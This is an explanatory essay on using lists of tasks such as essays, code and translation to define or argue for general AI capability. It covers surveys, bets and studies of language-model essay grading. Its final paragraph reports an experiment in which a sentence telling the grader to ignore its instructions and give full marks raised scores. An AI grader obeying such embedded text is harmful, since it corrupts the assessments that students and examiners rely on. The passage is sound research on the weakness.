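# Defining general AI capability by a list of tasks: essays, code, translation, transcription and spoken dialogue

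## What a list of tasks is meant to show about an AI system

A capability checklist is a list of varied tasks used to define general ability in an AI system or to argue that a system has it. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, a 2023 *Noema* essay by Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, and Norvig, a Stanford computer scientist, gives one such list. It says that the AI models of the day could answer questions, write stories, summarise, transcribe speech, translate, explain, make decisions, do customer support, use other software to take actions, and combine words with images. These were large language models, which learn to predict text (and now often images and audio) and do tasks that a user describes in words. The essay presents this range of tasks as one of five respects in which the models had already reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI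 differ, but most describe AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks.

Getting from a list like this to a conclusion like that takes five steps.

1. Choose the tasks. Each becomes an item on the list. Translation is on this one; chess, driving and bookkeeping are not.
2. Measure how well the system does each item, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or jobs with a scoring rule.
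3. Set a pass mark, the level of performance at which an item counts as done. "Translates" might mean conveying the gist of a news story, or it might mean producing a contract that both parties can safely sign.
4. Combine the results. The rule might require a pass on every item, or on most of them, or it might average the scores.
5. Infer generality, meaning how wide a range of different tasks the system can do competently. The range normally includes tasks that nobody put on the list.

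The *Noema* sentence takes the first step and then goes almost directly to the fifth. The words "can perform" replace both the measurement and the pass mark, and the word "and" serves as the combining rule. This is normal in an essay, and the full argument rests on more than this sentence. But a different choice at any skipped step can reverse the verdict even if the list stays the same.

### Three claims that use the same list

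The most modest claim is that a system is a general-purpose tool. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), a short web page introducing the report of that name, explains general-purpose AI to the public with the examples of writing, coding, translating and generating images. The term covers any model or system that can do many distinct tasks, whether or not it does them as well as people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, contrasts such systems with ones specialised for a single function or domain.

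That bar is low. The same report counts AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt models of this kind to related jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact. AlphaFold 3 would fail every item on the *Noema* list. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also includes systems that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks, and it excludes self-driving cars as narrow systems, meaning systems built or trained for one task or a fixed set of tasks. A self-driving car handles many different situations, but they all count as driving. So even the modest claim depends on how one divides activity into tasks, and there is no obviously correct way to do that.

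The second claim is that the system is AGI. Supporting it requires comparing the system with people and covering most of what people do with their minds, of which ten items are a small sample. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig address this by treating their items as examples from a much larger class. They write that frontier models are competent at "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", provided that someone can pose and answer it in ordinary language and measure the performance. These conditions exclude physical tasks and any task whose results nobody knows how to score.

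The third claim is that "AGI" means the ability to do these tasks. People rarely state this in essays, but they can easily end up assuming it when they use a list to settle an argument. Anyone drafting a law or a contract has a better reason to define the term this way, since a court can check a list of tasks more easily than it can check "general intelligence".

A reader can consistently accept the first claim and reject the other two. Much of the disagreement about whether AI is "already general" seems to arise because one person defends the tool claim while another attacks the AGI claim.

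### A list as definition and a list as evidence

If the list defines general capability, any system that passes it is generally capable by definition, and a critic can only object that the definition is a bad one. If the list is instead treated as evidence, passing it supports a claim about something beyond the list, which later findings can overturn.

Suppose a company takes ten separate programs, one for each task in the *Noema* sentence, and puts them behind a single menu. On the definitional reading, the company has built AGI. On the evidential reading, it has shown only that the ten programs work, which is almost no evidence about how the system would handle an eleventh task. Anyone who objects to calling this system AGI is treating the list as evidence.

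Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treat exam results as evidence of other abilities. When a person passes a well-made law or medical exam, we assume that they can answer a range of related questions and that they have the broad abilities people normally have. They point out that developers often tune a model narrowly to the kinds of question on the exam, in which case the same score does not support the same assumption. A score is evidence about other tasks only if test-takers of that kind who do well on the exam also tend to do well on those tasks. This is often true of people, and psychological test batteries rely on it, but the connection looks weaker for AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, drawing on evidence published before December 2025, describes systems that answered expert-level science questions but had trouble counting the objects in a picture.

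Elsewhere, the essay comes close to treating the test as a definition of AGI. Some critics say that a true AGI must be built in a particular way, for instance with explicit logical symbols. The essay replies that "the test itself should be sufficient", and that if it is not, the test should change. But we can only judge a test insufficient by some other standard, so even here the test stands in for something else. The essay's preference for a "multidimensional scorecard" over a yes-or-no verdict also fits better with treating the tasks as evidence, because a checklist that defines AGI has to be answered yes or no.

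If AGI always means something more than the agreed tasks, a sceptic can respond to every success by naming another task, and no result will ever count. Defining AGI by a list fixed in advance has the advantage of preventing this. But calling a system AGI then means only that it can do the tasks on the list, and readers will almost certainly take the term to mean more than ten items.

### From one program per task to one model for many

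Summarising an article and translating a paragraph are mundane jobs, but people offer them as signs of general intelligence because, for decades, each such job needed its own computer program. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give MYCIN, SYSTRAN and Deep Blue as examples.

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It displayed questions in English, and the physician typed single words or stock phrases in reply. According to McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, it scored better at this than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists under the same conditions. The program could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests, infection sites, antibiotics and treatments, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. If a user reported cholera bacteria in a patient's intestines,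 MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy observed that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but that the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then.

SYSTRAN, which could only translate, turned Russian technical documents into English for the US Air Force, roughly but usually well enough to follow. The European Commission adopted it in 1976 and found it difficult to extend to more languages. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but it could only play chess, and even its hardware was specialized, with 480 chips designed for the game. Expert performance on one task was no evidence of ability at others, and a system that could pass a varied checklist would have had to be something like a collection of separate programs.

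Machine learning changed how engineers built these systems but left them nearly as narrow. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues described the usual method, which was to collect examples of correct behaviour on one task, train a system to imitate them, and test it on further examples of the same kind. They wrote that this produced "narrow experts rather than competent generalists". Their alternative was GPT-2, an OpenAI model that they trained only to predict the next piece of text.

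A language model of this kind gives a text x, made up of pieces s₁ to sₙ, a probability by multiplying the probability of each piece given the ones before it:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model so that text people really wrote becomes more probable. Radford and colleagues explain how this can teach a model to translate. A single-task system learns p(output | input), for example which French sentence goes with a given English one. A general system has to learn p(output | input, task), since the same English sentence could call for a translation, a summary or a reply. People can state the task in words, so the request, the input and the answer form one string of text. A model that predicts the end of that string well has done the task.

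The web already contains many such strings. People quote a French remark and put the English in brackets after it, and predicting the bracketed English requires some translation. Radford and colleagues collected about 8 million documents by following links that users of the forum Reddit had rated well, expecting the text to contain demonstrations of many tasks. They asked the trained model for a summary by adding "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and letting the model continue. They asked for a translation by giving it example pairs in the form "english sentence = french sentence", then a new English sentence and an equals sign.

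OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the public announcement of GPT-2, listed reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarisation as tasks the model could do without task-specific training, and called its performance "rudimentary". GPT-2 did best at reading comprehension, where it matched or beat three of four comparison systems that had learned from more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs. Its summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of word overlap with reference summaries, while three sentences picked at random from the article being summarised scored 21.0 and the article's first three sentences scored 31.6. GPT-2's translations from English into French were slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent, and it answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly.

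GPT-2 is therefore a useful check on arguments from lists of tasks. In 2019 it could summarise, translate and answer questions if the pass mark was set low enough, but Radford and colleagues themselves judged it far from usable in practice. It was new for one model to do all of this, even poorly, without training on any of the tasks.

The next model, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times larger. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on tasks specified purely in text, without changing its internal settings. They gave it an instruction alone ("zero-shot"), an instruction with one worked example ("one-shot"), or as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On a trivia benchmark, GPT-3 scored 64.3%, 68.0% and 71.2% in the three conditions. The last score equalled or beat those of the best systems that were trained specifically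 for the test and, like GPT-3, answered without looking anything up. The task list now also included unscrambling words, three-digit arithmetic, and using a made-up word in a sentence after seeing its definition. Brown and colleagues were comparing the model with people, who can usually take on a new language task from a brief instruction or a couple of examples.

GPT-3's results were uneven, and it did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implies another. Brown and colleagues plotted an average over 42 benchmarks but warned readers not to treat it as a rigorous or meaningful benchmark in itself.

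"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" leaves open whether GPT-3 learned a task on the spot from the examples it was shown or recognised one it had picked up in training, and this matters a great deal for the fifth step. The paper suggests that the answer probably varies by task. GPT-3 must have learned translation in training, while unscrambling words looked more like something new. If recognition explains most of the successes, a long list of passes mainly shows how much the training text covered. If models really do learn from the prompt, the passes are better evidence about tasks nobody has tried yet. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig rely heavily on the second possibility. In their view, learning from the prompt extends a model's range from whatever the training data contained to anything a user can describe, and they classify even a system trained on many tasks as narrow if its engineers foresaw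 them all.

Developers have since made it much easier to ask a model to do these tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that after the initial training on prediction, developers train the model further, partly on selected examples and partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer. A user can now ask for a summary in plain language instead of typing "TL;DR:", as GPT-2 required.

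Models came to handle speech in a similar way. Speech, text and images are modalities, meaning kinds of input or output. A developer can convert a recording into a sequence of small units, much as text is split into words and word fragments, and train one model on both. The model then transcribes speech by predicting the text that goes with a stretch of sound. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig mention this method, along with feeding in the raw signal, and argue that in principle it extends to any known sense or form of movement.

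However, a product that handles speech need not work this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a single model that processes text, images and audio, from ChatGPT, a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. Either could transcribe, translate and hold a conversation. The difference matters little to someone buying a general-purpose tool. It does matter to an argument for AGI, because the more of the listed tasks separate components handle, the closer the system is to a collection of separate programs.

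## How tasks are chosen for the list

People may add a task to a capability checklist because a critic has said that machines will never do it, or because a new system has just done it. Forecasters also add tasks before anyone knows the outcome, so that they have a prediction to check later. How much a pass can show depends a lot on why the task was added.

### Tasks that machines were supposed to be unable to do

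Alan Turing's 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* contains two early lists. One is a set of sample questions for his imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The interrogator asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, the sum of 34,957 and 70,764, and a move in a simple chess endgame. The respondent declines to write the sonnet, gives a sum that is off by a hundred after half a minute, and finds the checkmate.

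All three are easy for language models in late 2026. But Turing meant them to show that an interrogator could raise almost any subject, not as a list to pass, since his respondent refuses one and fails another and might still seem human. The interrogator picks the questions during the conversation, so nobody on the machine's side can choose ones that suit it, which is an advantage over any published list. Turing left out the body because he did not want to penalise a machine "for its inability to shine in beauty competitions".

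His other list is of things that people told him no machine would ever do. They include having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. Turing thought that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, each of which had one very limited purpose. Machines in 1950 were generally that limited, and so was Deep Blue later.

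Doubters chose these items, so nobody can say they were picked to favor the machine. But many of them are impossible to score. Nobody has a test for enjoying strawberries, and whether language models learn from experience depends on what counts as learning. The models do now use words properly by any ordinary standard.

### Tasks that a new system has just done

OpenAI drew its task list for GPT-2 from what the system could already do. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did the same in *Noema*, listing only things that people were already using models for in 2023. This method suits an announcement, because readers want to know what the new system does, but it provides poor evidence about what else the system can do, because it leaves out the tasks the system failed at.

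In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues limited the bias from task selection by using public benchmarks and reporting the bad scores alongside the good ones. Shortening the results to "it can summarise and translate" removes this safeguard because it omits both the benchmarks and the scores.

### Tasks fixed in advance: the survey of AI researchers

The best-known list of this kind comes from a series of surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported researchers' 2016 forecasts for 32 specific tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covered the same tasks and seven new ones, in a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Each person gave forecasts for four tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. A task counted as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced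 laboratories could get it done within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to.

The list includes tasks similar to the familiar ones, but worded much more carefully than usual. The table gives the year by which the median respondent in 2016 thought there was a 50% chance of success. It also gives the verdict that Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, reached in February 2023.

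| Item | What counts as doing it | Even chance by | Levermore's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essay | A history essay that would earn high grades and get past plagiarism detectors | 2023 | Not met |
| Simple code | Short, readable Python for algorithms such as quicksort, given a specification and examples | 2026 | Met |
| Translation | About as good as an untrained person fluent in both languages, for most texts and most popular languages | 2023 | Not met |
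| Transcription | As good as a typical person, with varied accents and background noise | 2026 | Met |
| Telephone banking | As good as human operators, including on unusual requests, and no more annoying | 2022 | Not met |

These dates come from respondents whom the researchers asked for a year. Others gave the probability of success by a set year, which tends to produce later forecasts. Combining both groups, Grace and colleagues reported 2024 for translation and 2026 for school essays.

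They also described these as dates by which AI would "outperform" humans at translating languages and writing essays. The translation question was only about matching a bilingual person with no training as a translator, which a professional would find a very low bar. Short labels often suggest a harder task than the item describes, and readers generally remember the label.

In late 2026 the code item is trivial for current models. The essay and translation items are very probably met as worded, though "most popular languages" leaves some room for argument. Transcription is harder to settle because the result depends on how much noise and which accents the tester picks. Telephone banking, which the median respondent in 2016 expected to be met first, is the most doubtful of the five. A bank's system has to understand the caller, handle unplanned requests and make changes to the account, and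 whether it does this "without annoying customers more than humans" is a matter of opinion.

The forecasts for mathematics missed in the other direction. One task new in 2023 was to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, "without more input from humans". Respondents put this last of all 39 tasks, with an even chance after 27 years, or around 2050. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem, was found with AI and appeared in November 2026. OpenAI released AI solutions to two famous open problems in optimisation the same month, as Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in that field, described in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). There is still room to dispute how much people steered this work, and so whether it met the condition on human input, but the forecast was much too late on any reading.

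Fixing the list of tasks in advance stops people from tailoring it to the results, but it doesn't make them good at predicting which tasks are hard for AI. In 2016, someone who wanted a demanding test of generality might well have picked theorem-proving over telephone banking.

The survey also shows how much forecasts can vary with the way people divide up human activity. Grace and colleagues asked one group when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave an even chance by 2047. They asked another group when machines could do the same for every *occupation*, and the equivalent date was 2116. The dates are almost 70 years apart, although they should be close together if, as seems likely, occupations are made up of tasks. The researchers do not know the reason for the gap. They suspect that the framing affected the answers,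 but the questions differed in other ways too.

### Bets and forecasting questions

In 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, replied with an open letter and the offer of a bet. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of claims about AI. The five tasks, which he compiled with the computer scientist Ernest Davis, run from easy for most people to expert. The Next Web (2022) reprinted Marcus's predictions that in 2029 AI would still be unable to:

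- watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including who the characters are and what drives them;
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

The remaining two tasks were writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary-language description, and turning arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus (2022) wrote in *Fortune* that AGI would have to manage at least three of the five to pass. A system with no body could therefore pass without doing the kitchen task.

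A second bet followed in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks agreed on by Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he is right, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. Four of the tasks come from the Musk list, some of them reworded. The new ones are writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything, learning almost any new video game within minutes or hours, writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help.

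The terms address several problems that most lists ignore. Ten completely separate systems would not count, so a collection of single-purpose programs behind one menu would not qualify. The terms allow some tailoring to each task, using roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, because people also need to prepare before they can write a screenplay. Marcus and Brundage call eight passes "strong evidence" of generality, so they treat the list as evidence rather than a definition. A panel of judges has broad discretion over the result.

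That bet has another year to run. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts on the forum LessWrong, lists Marcus's prediction that no single system would manage more than four of the ten items by the end of 2025. The proof item now looks within reach, because OpenAI's November 2026 disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, one of the two optimisation problems that Huiberts described, passed Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. The bet's clarified rule is stricter in one respect, because a system must convert other people's proofs from all of 20 papers in different areas of mathematics. The Pulitzer and Oscar items will depend on the judges' taste.

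Metaculus, a website where people enter probabilities for future events, has questions about both bets. In *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters at one point gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. Forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that AI would achieve more than two of Marcus's earlier tasks before 2030, in which case he would lose the bet he offered Musk. The deadlines are two years apart, which accounts for some of the difference. Still, forecasters were confident of opposite results on two lists that Marcus wrote or co-wrote to test roughly the same thing.

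Metaculus also runs questions about AGI, each with its own list of tasks. The question about the first "general AI system" requires one unified system that can get through a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it as a machine, assemble a complicated model car, answer exam questions across many subjects, and solve job-interview programming problems. An easier question about a "weakly general" system replaces these with a simpler conversation test, sentences with ambiguous pronouns, school mathematics and the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Both lists deliberately mix unrelated tasks, which makes it harder for a system to pass by being good at only one kind of task. The lists also reflect what seemed difficult when the questions were written. There is no longer much doubt that AI can handle the exam questions and programming problems, so the harder question probably now depends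 on the model car and the long conversation.

### Choosing the tasks after seeing the results

Levermore's verdicts show how much the choice of tasks can affect the result. He judged that AI of one kind or another had met 10 of the 32 survey tasks by February 2023. Someone could have listed those ten and truthfully reported that AI did all of them, or listed ten of the other 22 and reported that it did none. Ten tasks drawn at random would have included about three that AI could do, on average, and the chance of drawing exactly the ten it could do was about one in 65 million. A perfect score would therefore be astonishing if the tasks were drawn at random, but it means almost nothing if the person choosing them had already seen the results.

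The enthusiast need not be dishonest. People naturally think first of the things they have seen a system do well.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) proposes a procedure for judging definitions of AGI, much of which addresses this problem. He rates each definition low, partial or high on five points: whether it can be turned into a test, whether it requires breadth, whether it is explicit about autonomy, whom or what it compares the system with, and whether its meaning stays stable over time. He rates a definition high for breadth only if it fixes its range of tasks beforehand or requires the system to cope with conditions nobody prepared it for. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies success and who may change the rules.

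Aguilera Briones then tries the procedure on a typical claim, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim succeeds only if AGI means superior performance on a chosen set of tasks. It fails under three other kinds of definition, including one based on psychologists' catalogue of human abilities. A definition based on replacing human labour gives no clear answer, and the last position he considers rejects yes-or-no verdicts. He concludes that people who claim a system is AGI can get the verdict they want by choosing the benchmark. He wrote the test claim himself, chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so his results are best read as a well-organised argument. His point about choosing the benchmark still seems clearly right, because it doesn't depend on the scores.

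The *Noema* list is open to this criticism. Even if its ten items only illustrate a much broader claim about information tasks, as its defenders can say, that claim needs its own evidence, and a few selected successes provide very little.

Critics also choose tasks that suit their case. *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023), written with Davis in reply to the *Noema* essay, lists things that models of the time got wrong: counting, five-digit multiplication, family relationships and the rules of chess. Marcus and Davis chose these examples because they were failures. That is entirely fair as a reply to the claim that models could do "pretty much any" information task, since a few good counterexamples can refute a claim about nearly everything. But their list is no better than the enthusiast's as an estimate of how much the models could do.

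Choosing tasks in advance doesn't remove every bias. Seven of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey are about playing games, including Go, StarCraft, Angry Birds and two versions of the Atari challenge, and an eighth is about explaining a computer's game moves. Much of the exciting research at the time was on games. The list gives games far more weight than they have in most people's lives, even though nobody chose the tasks to favour a particular system.

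### Dropping or raising items after a pass

The opposite complaint is that sceptics change the test once a machine passes it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes this case. People treated chess as a test of thinking until Deep Blue won, and then it mattered much less. When the language model GPT-4.5 passed a version of the Turing test in 2025, the news drew little attention. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people reclassify each ability as merely mechanical once a machine has it, to keep something special for humans. Most people in the mid-1990s would probably have called today's systems humanlike in intelligence if they had seen them.

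Removing a task from the list after a machine masters it can be the right response to evidence. People treated chess as a sign of intelligence because, in humans, playing it well seemed to draw on abilities that are useful elsewhere. Deep Blue then played it better than anyone but could do nothing else. This showed that a machine could play chess well without those broader abilities, which was a good reason to take chess off the list. That reason does not apply to translation or essays when one general-purpose model can do both and much else. A sceptic who drops those tasks needs a new reason, preferably one that would have seemed sensible before the model passed.

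Aguilera Briones offers a workable rule for telling a legitimate revision of the standard from an evasion. Whoever changes the standard should announce the change, keep a record of the old version and apply the new one only to future results.

By that rule, the survey does well. Grace and colleagues kept all 32 original tasks in 2023, including any that AI might already have achieved. The seven tasks they added are mostly hard, but they didn't raise the standard for AGI because the researchers never presented the list as one. Fixed wording helps, but people still interpreted the tasks differently and disagreed about which ones AI had achieved. In February 2023, Levermore considered winning the World Series of Poker done and the school essay not done. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, in the 2025 journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, lists the forecasts by date,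 and its October 2023 respondents expected the essay before the poker win. Even Levermore's own count of ten achieved tasks had a 90% range of 7 to 15.

Between 2022 and 2024, the pass mark for Marcus's lists rose from three tasks out of five to eight out of ten. The film task originally required a system to say accurately what is going on, and it now includes following plot twists, knowing when to laugh and summarising without spoilers. Marcus and Brundage class four of the ten tasks as at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do, so a system must pass at least two of those to reach eight. Someone who had been tracking progress against the 2022 list would understandably feel cheated by these changes.

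The changes to the task list can be reasonably defended. The second bet did not replace the first, whose date of 2029 still stands. Brundage accepted the terms freely, and the bet openly mixes criteria for AGI with criteria for matching leading humans. Some changes made the list easier for AI to satisfy. The bettors dropped cooking because they did not want the outcome to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus had also listed driving in an unfamiliar place, which the second bet omits too. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the proof item, the bettors published a softer version of it. All of this happened in public and before any verdict.

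The weakness is that people might conclude too much if an AI narrowly fails. Almost no human could pass eight of the ten tasks, and we do not usually take that to show that people lack general intelligence. A pass, however, would be impressive evidence of generality.

Critics also object when a definition lowers the bar. Marcus called the *Noema* essay "an epic act of goal-post shifting" for this reason, comparing it with criteria he had drawn up after consulting Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term AGI. Marcus took a short exchange with Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to mean that Legg also thought the essay had lowered the bar, which is some evidence that specialists had expected more. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had never accepted Marcus's criteria, so it is more accurate to say that they were using a different definition. Aguilera Briones makes a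 similar point in reply to people who think demanding definitions are rigged so that no near-term system can qualify. He considers it legitimate to argue about which standard should have authority, and thinks people should do so openly instead of settling the question through their choice of tasks.

### What the familiar tasks leave out

Essays and summaries, code, translation, transcription and spoken dialogue cover a lot of office work, but the usual tests of these tasks don't require lasting memory. A translator who has worked for a client for a year remembers which terms the client hates. A translation benchmark consists of separate passages, so a system that forgot everything after each one would score just as well. Aguilera Briones reports that a 2025 study, which measured AI models against the abilities of a well-educated adult, found long-term memory storage to be among the models'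 most serious weaknesses. Developers have had a year to work on this, but tests of the five tasks would not show whether memory had improved or declined.

Learning on the job is also missing from the list. A model can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt, as GPT-3 did, but the model itself doesn't change, whereas a new employee keeps what they learn and builds on it for months. Turing's critics included "learn from experience" in their list in 1950. The survey includes playing a random new computer game as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes of play, and the Marcus and Brundage bet has a similar video-game task. These items at least test learning over minutes or hours, which an essay prompt does not.

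The list includes no physical work. The survey does, with tasks such as folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee, assembling any LEGO set from the instructions, and installing the electrical wiring in a new house. Respondents in 2023 gave AI an even chance of being able to do the wiring within 17 years. Someone can reasonably leave such tasks out, as Turing did, by limiting the claim to cognitive ability, but the conclusion must then be limited in the same way. Wiring a house arguably also takes a lot of thinking, so it may not be right to exclude it as purely physical work.

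The five tasks also overlap a great deal, so passing an additional one adds less evidence of general capability than it would if they had less in common. Essays, code and translation all take text in and produce text. Transcription also produces text, but from audio. A developer can build spoken dialogue by joining transcription to a text model and a program that reads the replies aloud, so that program may be the only component the other tasks don't cover.

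Levermore's verdicts suggest that the overlap matters in practice. Of his 32 tasks, 13 are mainly about language or code, though sorting them by subject involves some judgement. AI had met six of those 13 by early 2023, compared with one of the seven about playing games and none of the three that need a robot. He found that AI had moved faster than researchers had forecast in text generation and coding, and more slowly than forecast in games and robotics. Judging AI's general progress in 2023 by essays, code and translation therefore meant judging it by the area where it was moving fastest.

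## Essays and summaries

People who say that a system "can write an essay" may mean at least four different things, and each needs its own test.

| What "can write an essay" may mean | What would test it |
|---|---|
| It produces a fluent page | Reading the page |
| It earns a pass or a high grade | Putting its essay among students' essays, with markers who do not know which is which |
| Readers prefer its text to an expert's | Asking readers to choose between the two without knowing who wrote them |
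| It makes an argument that is true and new | Checking its claims against sources, and comparing it with what other people have already argued |

Current models write fluently on almost any subject, so fluency no longer distinguishes them. The other three tests depend heavily on who judges, because an essay, unlike a computer program, can't be checked by running it.

### How people grade essays

Examiners usually work from a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) describes the rubric for Estonia's national essay exams, which has nine criteria worth up to three points each, including argumentation, use of source texts, vocabulary and punctuation. Some are matters of taste, such as whether the title is "captivating". Two examiners mark each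 final-year essay independently, and a third steps in if their scores are more than 30% apart, which happened with 8.5% of essays in 2024. Of that year's 96 appeals, 60% ended in a higher score.

Researchers often measure agreement between two raters with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ) / (Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ), where wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / (K − 1)²

Here K is the number of score levels, and Oᵢⱼ is the number of essays that got score i from one rater and score j from the other. Eᵢⱼ is the number expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. On a six-point scale, a one-point disagreement has a weight of 0.04 and a three-point disagreement 0.36, so the measure penalizes small disagreements lightly. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (Rangel and Davalos, 2026) gives 0.745 as the agreement between human raters on a large set of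 American school essays, and 0.70 as the level an automatic scorer needs for operational use.

University markers can agree much less than that. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites research on UK psychology degrees in which the correlation between two people's marks for the same work was as low as 0.47 in one compulsory unit and as high as 0.93 in another. One excellent mark for one AI essay is therefore weak evidence.

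Researchers can increase agreement between graders by rewarding it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), graders with postgraduate degrees had a better chance of winning a $10 bonus if their scores resembled other graders' scores for the same essays. This discourages careless marking, but it also gives graders a reason to give the score they expect from others instead of their own.

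### Using models as graders

Automatic essay scoring goes back to a 1966 system that predicted marks from features such as word count, sentence length and punctuation. Today researchers often give the essay and the rubric to a language model instead. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews 65 studies of this method and reports agreement with people ranging from 0.00 to 0.97, depending on the setting.

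Rangel and Davalos had 22 models score essays. The 18 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each scored 1,000 essays, and the best reached an agreement of 0.604. The best of the four proprietary models, Claude Fable 5.1, reached 0.748, about the same as human raters. But it scored only 50 essays, so the true figure could plausibly be between 0.59 and 0.85.

The open-weight models' scores clustered in the middle of the scale. Essays that people had scored 6 averaged 4.00 from the models, and essays that people had scored 1 averaged 2.15. The models' scores were also less closely tied to essay length, with a correlation of 0.42 for the typical model and 0.73 for human raters. Rangel and Davalos then used 100 human-scored essays to convert word counts into grades. These grades agreed with human raters at 0.688, better than any of the open-weight models' scores did. A scorer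 can therefore agree with people quite well by using length alone, though this doesn't prove that the human raters were biased, since students with more to say probably do write more.

Corsi and colleagues found the same bunching when GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three UK universities. If human markers put two assignments 10 points apart, the models typically put them 2.5 to 3 points apart. Averaging the three models didn't fix this because they mostly made the same mistakes. The averaged model mark correlated reliably with 20 of 33 measured features of the text, most of them linguistic, such as vocabulary and readability, while the human mark correlated with five. Some of that gap is probably there because averaging removes noise, but the gap suggests that the models give more credit for surface features of the writing than human markers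 do.

Model graders' scores sometimes track human graders' scores closely. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a model's scores for 117 responses had a correlation of 0.95 with the average of two human graders, who used the same task-specific rubrics. But a detailed rubric does not always help. In the study by Corsi and colleagues, none of the three models became more accurate when given the full university rubric.

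The best-known complaint about model judges, that they favour long answers, comes mostly from tests in which a model chooses between two replies. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most models favoured the longer reply, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the concise one. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no such bias in 21 model judges but warns against generalising from its one setup. On the school essays, models scored short essays higher than people did and long essays lower. It seems safest to check for length bias in each new setting without assuming its direction.

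Models may also favour their own writing, as *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found with models that judge responses to text and images. This is difficult to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model's own text may really be better. Karjus and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4.1 write 20 Estonian exam essays and then grade them. Nineteen got the full 27 points. Real students averaged 18.2 from GPT-4.1 and 13.95 from human examiners. GPT-4.1 had the criteria both when it wrote and when it graded, so the experiment mainly shows that a model can write to a published rubric. Without human marks for those 20 essays, it provides little evidence of how GPT-4.1 compares with students.

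The same researchers found that a student could easily cheat a model grader. They added one sentence to each of 100 student essays, telling the grader to ignore its instructions and award the maximum score. Scores rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27.

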